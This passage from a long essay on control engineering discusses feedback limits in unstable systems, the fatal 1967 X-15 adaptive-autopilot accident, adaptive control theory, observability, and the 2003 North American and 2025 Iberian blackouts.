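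Gunter Stein's lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989), published with notes on later events as Stein (2003), compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The designer can likewise move the extra error to other frequencies but not remove it. Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, argues that spreading the error thinly over very high frequencies would not work, because the loop would have to follow an exact response at frequencies where engineers do not know how the equipment behaves. He calls the range in which they do know this the *available bandwidth*. A poor model of the regulated system therefore still limits the designer, because it narrows the range in which the extra error can be put.

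### Aircraft and a reactor

Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable at some speeds that a deviation in pitch could double in about 0.12 seconds. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, because above that the fuselage flexed unpredictably and the computers sampled too slowly. From these figures and the performance the designers wanted, Stein calculates that *S* would reach at least about 1.75 whatever controller they chose.

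Military rules required the loop to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, before it became unstable. Stein's best design tolerated 35 degrees. Several teams had used automated design methods that hid this limit, and they accepted it only late in the project, after heated arguments. The foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a history of the programme, describes letters from technical experts who warned against flying the aircraft because it was too unstable. The aircraft flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

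The Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable, crashed on landing in February 1989. Investigators attributed the accident to oscillations that arose when the control surfaces could not move as fast as the control system commanded. Engineers redesigned the system, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. With limited controls, feedback can stabilise an unstable system only against deviations below a certain size, because even the strongest available correction is too late or too weak for larger ones.

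Stein also offers what he calls his own, simplified interpretation of the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Before the accident, automatic control held the power steady at 200 megawatts of heat while more and more control rods came out of the core. Only six to eight remained, although the rules required at least 30. The operators had also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down. When the steam increased during a test, the controller inserted its rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect.

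### From the operator to the designer

Operators of Black's amplifier no longer need to understand most of what it is doing. A technician can run the line without knowing the gain of any valve or why it has changed. The designer no longer has to predict that gain exactly, but still has to know the feedback path, the lag round the loop over a very wide band of frequencies, and the load at which the amplifier stops working properly. Bell Labs took years to acquire that knowledge. The patent office, whose experts said the device would not work, granted Black's patent only in December 1937.

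Feedback can also make it harder to notice that a system is close to failing. If valves lose half their gain but the output changes by only 0.1%, an operator who watches only the output will probably miss the loss. Black found that the gain stayed nearly constant almost up to the point of overload. At Chernobyl, operators could not tell from the steady power reading how few control rods were left.

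To anticipate such a limit, an operator must watch the regulator's output (the dial in the workshop or the rods in the reactor) and know how much capacity is left. That requires far less knowledge than designing the loop. The operators at Chernobyl had a written minimum number of rods, but Stein concludes that they did not appear to understand the instability that made it necessary. He suspects the designers did not either, since they relied on paper rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable range when they could have built equipment to enforce them.

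## The X-15's adaptive autopilot: learning to control an unknown system

Black's amplifier tolerated valves of unknown gain because its designers knew how the rest of the loop behaved. In a very fast aircraft, the loop changes during a single flight. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 released it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet. The air there was so thin that a tail movement that could turn the aircraft sharply at lower altitudes did almost nothing.

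In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains of the dampers, which opposed unwanted rotation. The third carried the MH-96, a Honeywell autopilot that adjusted its own gain in flight. A regulator that changes its own settings in response to how the system behaves is called *adaptive*.

### A gain close to the limit

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that a circuit turned each command into the response the designers wanted. In pitch, this response approached the commanded rate with a time constant of half a second. The autopilot multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by its gain, and moved the tail accordingly. A high gain kept the aircraft close to the desired response even if its aerodynamics changed, but if the gain was too high, the loop oscillated, as Black's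 amplifiers did when they sang.

The highest safe gain depended on how strongly the tail acted on the aircraft. The MH-96 did not measure this, so it detected the start of an oscillation instead. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a filter picked out movements at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable, and a circuit compared their strength with a fixed reference. Motors raised the gain when the movements were weaker than the reference and lowered it when they were stronger. The gain therefore rose in thin air and fell in thick air, without any reading of speed or altitude.

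The rule had three weaknesses. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements produced some signal at the filter's frequency, so they lowered the gain when nothing was wrong with the loop. A very large command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, letting the gain rise past the limit. Finally, the control linkage had some slack. In quiet flight the movements were too small to take up the slack, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted too high. The next larger movement then set the controls shaking.

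### The flights before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights, the highest to 354,200 feet. NASA found that designing it had not required accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, the autopilot gave acceptable handling even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft without it. It was most useful on re-entry, when it damped oscillations before the air became thick enough to make them dangerous. One pilot reported that it left him time to check his instruments and sightsee.

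However, the X-15 did not strictly need an adaptive autopilot. Except in thin air, pilots rated the fixed-gain X-15s about as highly as the adaptive one, and Thompson and Welsh report that the fixed-gain aircraft handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. They add that where one gain was not enough, engineers could have switched between a few fixed gains.

Adaptation also hid faults. Eight electronic components failed without affecting performance in flight, and only maintenance technicians noticed. If one of the autopilot's two channels failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch corrections used all their available movement, so the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

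### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 on its sixty-fifth flight. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to produce electrical arcs. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that managers had not required anyone to test such equipment for flight conditions. The electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes.

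It lowered the autopilot's gain, which would have mattered little in thick air. But the MH-96 also controlled small rockets that turned the aircraft when the air was too thin for the tail to do so. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the MH-96 armed the rockets when the average gain reached the 90% level and disarmed them when the gain fell to 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that the rockets stayed disarmed for nearly all of the coasting phase, and that no instrument showed this to the pilot.

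Shortly after the highest point, Adams switched to a second stick that controlled the rockets directly. He had earlier set his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots seldom used. His corrections would have been right for the instrument's ordinary mode, but they turned the nose further from the direction of flight. At 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways and went into a spin.

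The spin stopped at about 120,000 feet, leaving the aircraft in an upside-down dive. By then the autopilot's gain was at its maximum, because the rapid rotation and Adams's large commands had masked the signals that would normally have lowered it. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees, as fast as their actuators could move them. Adams could no longer control pitch or roll. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and he died.

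*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### The autopilot's share of the blame

According to Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance started the accident and the autopilot's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. In between, the ground controllers missed several warnings. Adams had reported computer and instrument warning lights, and one controller had seen that the aircraft's transmitted altitude and speed disagreed with radar. A minute before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller was still telling him his heading was good. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the flight in time.

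According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned experiments. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions, which makes it hard to count pilot error as an independent cause.

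The autopilot contributed in two ways. It used its gain to estimate air conditions instead of measuring them, and electrical noise made that estimate wrong. Later, saturation hid the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. Thompson and Welsh put only part of the blame on adaptation, because faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. They still hold it partly responsible because its designers had meant it to work despite such compromises. Switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented the oscillation too. Adams was supposed to do so when he changed sticks and apparently forgot. He did not need to understand the gain changer to switch the autopilot off, but he had no indication that the gain changer was failing.

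In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation. They assumed the disturbance had made one tail surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, dived and spun, and the autopilot's gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the exaggerated wing-rocking that preceded the real drift, or the recovery from the spin. The assumed fault is therefore a possible cause, but the flight record that Thompson and Welsh describe shows lowered gains and disarmed rockets.

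The simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault when a modern adaptive controller replaced the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes such a controller, which allows for the limited travel of the tail. The earlier paper claims that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. A simulation of one assumed fault cannot establish that, especially since a new controller would not have changed the attitude display or the advice from the ground.

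### Adjusting to a reference model

Modern designs often use *model-reference adaptation*, which adjusts the regulator according to the difference between the system and a model of the desired behaviour. Suppose a deviation *x* changes at the rate *x*′ = *ax* + *u*, where *u* is the regulator's action and *a* is unknown. If *a* is positive, the deviation grows when left alone. Let the desired behaviour be *x*ₘ′ = −*x*ₘ + *r*, where *r* is the command. The regulator applies *u* = *r* − *kx* and adjusts its gain by

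*k*′ = *x*(*x* − *x*ₘ)

The ideal gain is *a* + 1, which would make the system behave exactly like the model. If *e* is the error *x* − *x*ₘ, then *e*² + (*k* − *a* − 1)² changes at the rate −2*e*², so it never rises, and it falls whenever there is an error. If the command is bounded, the error therefore tends to zero for any value of *a*.

If the command is zero and the model is at rest, the rule becomes *k*′ = *x*², so any deviation raises the gain. Take *a* = 5, with *x* starting at 1 and *k* at 0. Dividing *x*′ by *k*′ and integrating gives

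*x*² = 1 + 10*k* − *k*²

The deviation grows until *k* reaches 5, where *x* is √26, or about 5.1. After that it shrinks, and *k* settles near 10.1.

The regulator never determines the value of *a*. If the deviation had started at 10, the gain would have settled near 16.2, although *a* was still 5. The proof guarantees only that the deviation eventually disappears. Because *a* is unknown, the deviation temporarily grows, and an aircraft that breaks up at a deviation of 4 would not survive this.

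### Identifying the system

Another approach is to estimate the unknown numbers and then calculate a regulator from them. Slides by the control engineer Hovakimyan trace this approach to a self-tuning controller that Kalman proposed in 1958. Estimating a system's equations from records of its behaviour is called *system identification*.

Suppose *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*, with *a* and *b* unknown. If an operator holds the system steady at *x* = 1 with *u* = −2, every measurement gives the same equation, 0 = *a* − 2*b*. The values *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 fit it, but so do *a* = 4 and *b* = 2. Briefly changing *u* would distinguish between these two possibilities.

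*Persistent excitation* is the condition that the signals keep varying enough to reveal all the parameters. With φ for the pair (*x*, *u*) written as a column, it requires a time *T* and a positive number α such that, over every interval of length *T*,

∫ φφᵀ d*t* ≥ α*I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. In other words, no combination of *x* and *u* may stay close to zero throughout the interval. In the steady example, 2*x* + *u* is always zero, so the condition fails.

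Good regulation tends to violate this condition because it keeps the system still. It can also make the input depend entirely on the state. Under a fixed rule *u* = −*kx*, the system follows *x*′ = (*a* − *bk*)*x*, so even a very long record can be used to estimate only *a* − *bk*, not *a* and *b* separately. The MH-96 had a similar problem in quiet flight, when there was too little movement to produce the oscillation that marked the limit.

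Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, studied this conflict in a series of papers in 1960 and 1961. In his theory of *dual control*, each action both steers the system and serves as an experiment on it. Suppose a deviation starts at 1 and each action *u* changes it by *bu*, where *b* is fixed but unknown and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The regulator has two moves, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the squared deviations after each move. A regulator that plans only one step ahead does nothing, because any action would raise the expected square from 1 to 1 + *u*², so the sum is 2. A regulator that plans both moves together can try *u* = 0.1, measure which way the deviation moves, and cancel it on the second move, which reduces the expected sum to 1.01.

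With noisy measurements, a nudge of 0.1 might be too small to detect, and a larger one would disturb the system more. The exact solution depends on everything the regulator might learn later, which is usually too much to compute. The method also requires a tolerable experiment, and some experiments do irreversible harm.

### How little a regulator can know in theory

The rule *k*′ = *x*² still works only if the designer knows which way *u* pushes. If the action worked backwards, the deviation in the example would become infinite after about half a second. In the early 1980s the control theorist A. Stephen Morse conjectured that designing a regulator required knowing this direction in advance. Roger Nussbaum (1983) disproved this in *Some Remarks on a Conjecture in Parameter Adaptive Control*.

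A simplified version of his regulator applies *u* = *k*² cos(*k*) *x*, again with *k*′ = *x*². As *k* rises, the feedback pushes alternately one way and the other, with increasing strength. Eventually it pushes the right way strongly enough to eliminate the deviation, and *k* stops rising. With *a* = 5 and a starting deviation of 1, the deviation peaks at about 14.1 if a positive *u* raises *x*, and about 9.5 if it lowers *x*. The peak was 5.1 when the direction was known.

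Bengt Mårtensson (1985) went further in *The Order of Any Stabilizing Regulator Is Sufficient A Priori Information for Adaptive Stabilization*. He proved that, for a linear system, a designer needs to know only how many memory variables some successful regulator would have. His regulator searches through the possible settings, and the search slows to a halt as the deviation disappears. Such regulators are called *universal stabilizers*.

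Ashby had built a forerunner in 1948. His *homeostat* had four electrically connected units, each with a pivoting magnet. When a magnet swung too far, a switch gave its unit a new setting, chosen without regard to whether it would help. The switching continued until all four magnets stayed near the centre. With 25 settings per unit, there were 390,625 combinations. The homeostat could safely try bad combinations because a magnet that swung too far did no damage. A universal stabilizer may likewise allow an enormous deviation before it finds a setting that works.

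### Small omissions from the model

These proofs assume that the equations have the right form. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested that assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). They took a simple system that tolerates any amount of corrective feedback and added a fast, well-damped component that the designer had left out. With that component, any feedback gain above about 17 makes the system unstable. In their simulations, a sustained disturbance or a command at an unfavourable frequency gradually pushed standard adaptive regulators into instability.

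The earlier example has the same weakness. If the correction acts a tenth of a second late, gains above about 12.7 make the system unstable. Suppose the gain has settled at 10.1 and a constant push of strength 1 then acts on the system. The push keeps *x* slightly above zero, so the gain *k* keeps rising and passes 12.7 in under two minutes. Meanwhile the deviation shrinks from about 0.20 to 0.13, so performance appears to improve until shortly before the system becomes unstable.

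Engineers can cap the gain or stop adapting when the error is small, but to do so they need to know how high the gain can safely go or how large ordinary disturbances are. They must also account for actuator limits. In F-16 simulations, *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) found that an adaptive controller became unstable when its commands were limited but its adjustment rule did not account for the limits. With such precautions, adaptive control has found practical uses. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists unmanned aircraft and industrial processes, where equipment ages or drifts and the regulator needs retuning.

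### Learning from limited data

Older theorems mostly describe what happens eventually, while finite-sample results limit how much performance is lost to learning within a given time. In *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster study a linear system with random disturbances and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviations and actions. Their regulator acts on its current estimates and adds small random nudges for excitation. Its total penalty exceeds that of a regulator that knew the system from the start by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of time. Over a run 100 times as long, this excess is about ten times as large, so the excess per step falls to about a tenth. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in general.

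However, their regulator starts with a rule that already keeps the system stable. Xinyi Chen and Elad Hazan (2021) drop that assumption in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* and prove that, in the worst case, the losses incurred while learning grow exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever method the regulator uses. The large transients of universal stabilizers therefore come partly from the problem itself, and a better adjustment rule cannot always avoid them.

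Engineers can avoid many of these problems by doing the early experiments in simulation. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Robin Ferede and colleagues at the same university trained racing networks on simulated drones whose physical properties varied at random. Networks trained without this variation failed on real drones. With more variation, the networks were more reliable but flew more slowly. One network could fly two drones of quite different sizes without estimating which one it was flying, because it calculated the motor commands from the drone's current state alone. The designers still needed some idea of the real drones to decide how widely the simulated ones should vary.

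## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025: states that operators could not see

The racing networks from Delft could control drones of unknown size because they always received the drone's current state. Grid operators measure only some quantities at some places, and must infer the rest or do without it. Whether they can do without it depends on how the unmeasured part of the grid behaves when nobody acts on it.

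### Kalman's rank test

Suppose a system has two state variables that change in steps. A regulator measures *x*₁, which grows by a factor of 1.2 each step if left alone. Nobody measures *x*₂, which is multiplied by *a* each step and has no effect on *x*₁. In matrix form, the state follows *x*(next) = *Ax* + *Bu* and the reading is *y* = *Cx*, where *u* is the regulator's action. The rows of *A* are (1.2, 0) and (0, *a*), and *C* is (1, 0).

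Kalman's test stacks *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on until there is one row for each state variable. The system is observable if the number of independent rows, called the *rank*, equals the number of state variables. Here the rows are (1, 0) and (1.2, 0). The second is 1.2 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable, however many readings the regulator takes.

Suppose *a* is 0.5. If the regulator applies *u* = −0.7*x*₁, *x*₁ halves at every step, and *x*₂ halves without any control. After ten steps both are below a thousandth of their starting values. The system is *detectable*, because the part that nobody can work out shrinks towards zero by itself.

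If *a* is 1.1, no feedback from the measurement can keep *x*₂ near zero, even if the regulator has a lever that moves *x*₂. Two copies of the system could start with the same *x*₁, but with *x*₂ at 0 in one and 1 in the other. The regulator gets the same readings from both, so it takes the same actions, which shift *x*₂ equally in both. The gap between the copies therefore grows by 10% a step and reaches about 117 after 50 steps, so *x*₂ must then be more than 58 units from zero in at least one copy.

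A small coupling changes the result. Let a tenth of *x*₂ leak into the measured variable, so that *x*₁(next) = 1.2*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + *u*. The rows are now (1, 0) and (1.2, 0.1), the rank is 2, and two readings reveal the hidden variable:

*x*₂ = 10 × (second reading − 1.2 × first reading − *u*)

With no action, readings of 1.00 and 1.25 give *x*₂ = 0.5. If the second reading is too high by 0.01, the formula gives 0.6, because it multiplies errors in that reading by ten (and errors in the first by twelve). With a coupling of 0.001, it would multiply errors in the second reading by a thousand, and the system would still pass Kalman's test. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise, but *x*₂ keeps growing in the meantime.

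In a linear system, a regulator that sees only the measurements can make all deviations die away if and only if deviations die away on their own in any part of the state that the measurements don't reveal (the system is detectable) and in any part that the regulator cannot influence (it is stabilizable). The regulator usually runs a copy of the system's equations, corrects the copy whenever its predicted reading differs from the real one, and acts as though the copy were the true state. For a mode that grows by a factor of 1.1 each step, the readings must also carry at least log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14, bits of information per step.

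### How a control room estimates the state

Power companies use the term observability in almost its technical sense. The state of a transmission grid consists of the voltage at each substation and its *phase angle*, which is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. Until recently, few instruments could measure phase angles directly. A program called a *state estimator* therefore finds the state that best fits readings of voltages and power flows from across the grid, usually by minimising the sum of the squared mismatches. The readings determine the state only if they pass a rank test like Kalman's, and engineers install more instruments than the test requires so that they can detect a faulty one.

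Suppose three identical lines join substations A, B and C. In a simplified model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends, so the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. If the meters read 30 megawatts (MW) from A to B, 20 from B to C and 56 from A to C, the first two readings add up to 50, which is 6 less than the third. The best fit spreads this difference evenly across the three readings and gives 32, 22 and 54.

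The estimator also needs a correct map of which lines are in service. Suppose the true flows are 30, 20 and 50 MW, and the line from A to C disconnects. All the power now goes through B, so the meters read 80, 70 and 0. If the program's map still shows the lost line, the best fit is 30, 20 and 50, the same as the flows before the fault. The only warning is that every reading differs from the fit by 50 MW. A well-designed estimator reports such a mismatch as a failure to solve, which leaves the operators without an estimate until someone corrects the map.

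### 14 August 2003

That kind of failure occurred in the American Midwest on the day of the largest blackout in North American history. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours with a state estimator.

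At about 12:15, MISO's estimator stopped giving usable results because it lacked the correct status of a line in Indiana. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to set the program to run automatically again. By the time colleagues noticed, another line had gone out of service, and the results were again unusable because the program still treated that line as in service. The estimator returned to normal operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the collapse began to spread.

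At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and the operators did not realise it. They were used to hearing about any fault from an alarm, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a brief fault on a shared line, the operators had no matching alarm and discounted the report. Technicians restarted a computer at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

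Three high-voltage lines then sagged into overgrown trees and failed one after another. The first disconnected at 15:05, carrying only 44% of the power it was built for. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The second line was at 88% when it disconnected at 15:32, and the third was at 93% when it disconnected at 15:41. Smaller lines around Akron also began to fail. At 16:05:57 a protective device disconnected the line between Sammis and Star because the heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Over the next seven minutes the collapse spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

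The cascade became unstoppable an hour after the first of these line failures. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the cascade, although it may already have been too late by 15:46, when people began to grasp the danger. Its *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

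Most of FirstEnergy's instruments had kept working. The grid's state was still largely observable in Kalman's sense, which means that someone could have worked it out by processing the measurements. The operators did not have the result. Better screens would not have fixed every problem, though. The Task Force named four groups of causes, and it listed inadequate understanding of the system separately from inadequate awareness of its current condition. The other two were poor tree trimming and weak diagnostic support from the regional coordinators.

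### 28 April 2025

The Spanish and Portuguese grids failed much faster, and the failure involved a different quantity, *reactive power*. An alternating-current grid carries it alongside the power that does useful work, and it flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the voltage nearby, while equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Operators can hold the voltage down by connecting *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power stations absorb more.

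Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the report by a European panel of 49 experts, describes two episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still within the normal range, below 420 kilovolts (kV). It then began to climb at many points.

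| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
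| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The panel's own slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), call it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators.)

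The voltage kept rising because generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. Spain's rules made this worse. Renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high.

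Operators could not see several of the quantities involved. Rooftop solar systems and other units under 1 MW were largely unmonitored, and neither the transmission operator nor the local networks could control them. Data from two solar inverter manufacturers later showed that many of these systems had switched off as the voltage rose. Some larger generators had protective devices set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, a fault that shows only when the voltage gets that high. Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores a Red Eléctrica y las grandes energéticas* (2026) adds that nobody monitored in real time the difference between the reactive power the operator expected from power stations and what they delivered. Even afterwards, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish why most of the units in one group of disconnections had tripped.

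Yet the operators could see the voltage on the main grid the whole time. They lacked a fast enough way to lower it. ENTSO-E's slides show that at 12:32 they had about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity connected, having disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. The voltage limit also left hardly any margin. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on lines where most of Europe allows 420, and some generators were allowed to disconnect at 435. Better measurements would therefore have achieved little in the last minute, but during the morning they might have shown how small the margin was while there was still time to bring in more power stations.

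The panel's recommendations address both problems. For measurement, it wants operators to see their reserves of reactive power in real time, check generators' protective settings, study how small solar systems behave, and install more instruments that record phase angles and fast swings. For control, it wants automatic switching for shunt reactors, the 420 kV limit, and generators that adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible.

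### The dispute over who should have controlled the voltage

In a statement on the final report, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), denies any failure. It points out that the panel did not list the company's planning for that day among the causes. It argues that operators plan for the loss of any single element, but at least nine incorrect disconnections occurred while the voltage was within limits. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen when conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power.

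The generators reply that the operator should have called on more of them. Aelec, the association that includes the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, said in a statement quoted by the news site Spain in English that its members had met their obligations and that Red Eléctrica had resources available to control the voltage but chose not to use them. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, gives this some support, though Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it. It found that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled for 28 April than for any other day recorded in 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI says such switching can make a grid's condition harder to follow. Renewable energy associations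 said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law did not then allow their plants to help control voltage.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The panel found that several conventional power stations fell short of the required absorption, as Red Eléctrica says. But it also found that the rules set no standard for how quickly the stations should respond and no financial penalty for falling short. If the shortfall was decisive, the lack of any real-time check on it matters more, because the operator was relying on a response it was not measuring.

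Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC (2026), has opened proceedings against companies on both sides, but stresses that the charges do not in themselves attribute the blackout to anyone. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator classed only three cases as very serious: one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, one against Iberdrola and one against a nuclear operator. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) says that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave the grid operator's until last.

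### Frequency control without a map of the network

The same grids also regulate their frequency continuously, using very little information. In Europe the alternating current completes 50 cycles a second. When demand exceeds generation, the rotating parts of generators supply the missing energy and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole connected network. A controller at any power station can detect this from the speed of its own generator.

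Each controller then follows a simple rule called *droop*. With a typical setting of 5%, a fall in frequency of 5%, or 2.5 cycles a second, would take a station from zero to full power, and smaller falls have a proportional effect. If Δ*f* is the change in frequency and *P* the station's capacity, the change in output is

Δ*P* = −*P* × Δ*f*/2.5

Suppose a power station that supplies 1,000 MW fails and a hundred stations of 1,000 MW each remain, all with capacity to spare. If the frequency fell by one cycle per second, each would add 400 MW, and together they would add 40,000 MW. The frequency therefore settles only 0.025 cycles per second lower, where each station supplies an extra 10 MW and together they replace the lost 1,000 MW. The controllers need no information about which station failed, where it was or how the lines run.

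Because the response is proportional, a small error remains, as it did with the first cruise control. A slower, central controller removes this error by integral action, using a little more information, mainly the power flowing across the borders of its area.

Generators can correct frequency without a map of the network because frequency is nearly the same everywhere and reflects the balance of the whole network. It does not show which lines are overloaded, so it gave no useful warning in Ohio. Voltage varies from place to place, and the reactive power that controls it does not travel far, but a generator can still respond without a map by absorbing more reactive power when its own voltage rises. The panel's recommendation that renewable plants stop using a fixed power factor is a request for this kind of local feedback.

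Red Eléctrica (2025) attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal to voltage control and reports that the grid had more than the recommended inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency. The panel's simulations showed that even more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but this could not stop high voltage from causing generators to disconnect. EPRI notes that cutting demand can sometimes raise the voltage further.

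### Hidden states that grow

Grid operators do not need to know which kettles are on, because the effects of individual kettles average out. For the same reason, they could ignore individual rooftop solar systems on most days, but these unmonitored systems can become dangerous when the voltage is close to the level at which they disconnect. If 100 MW of generation disconnects and the resulting rise in voltage disconnects another 50 MW, then 25 MW and so on, the losses stop at about 200 MW. If the voltage is so close to that level that losing the first 100 MW disconnects another 120 MW, the losses grow until little is left to disconnect.

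In Ohio, the hidden state that grew was the height of the trees under the power lines. No instrument in the control room showed the gap between a branch and a wire, but a utility does not need one if it cuts every tree back on a fixed schedule. This is consistent with the proof about *x*₂, which assumed that an action shifts the hidden variable by the same amount whatever its value. Trimming instead returns trees of different heights to the same safe height. A regulator can therefore control a growing state that it never measures if it can reset that state often enough.

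Premise 3, that a regulator cannot correct a state it cannot observe, holds for hidden states that grow and that nobody can reset. Identifying those states takes more understanding than droop control does. Engineers were familiar with every quantity that mattered in Spain, but *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) names an overlooked interaction between power swings and voltage stability as the direct cause. By damping the swings, which they could see, operators used up a margin that they could not see well enough.

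## Thalidomide and drug approval: errors that cannot be corrected afterwards

Engineers restored power in Ohio and Spain within days. The damage from other errors remains even after the cause is removed, so it matters a great deal whether a regulator acts before or after the first error.

### Acting on the error or on its cause

Conant and Ashby called error control inferior because a feedback regulator detects a disturbance only through the deviation that the disturbance has already caused. If the regulator prevented every deviation, it would have no information to act on, so some variation in the outcome has to remain. A regulator that gets its information directly from the cause may in principle be perfect. In their example of a cow, nerves in the skin normally trigger the response to cold, and the brain centre that responds to cooled blood acts only as a reserve.

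A control engineer can reply that feedback with integral action removes a constant error completely, as it did for the cruise control on the 1% hill. The claim that feedback is inferior therefore applies only to the *transient*, the period between the disturbance and the recovery.

During that transient, the car was 5 mph too slow in the first second, 2.5 mph in the next, then 1.25 and so on. This left it about 15 feet behind where it would otherwise have been, and it stays that far behind even after its speed recovers. The rule could not have avoided this, because it reaches the extra half degree of throttle only by adding up errors.

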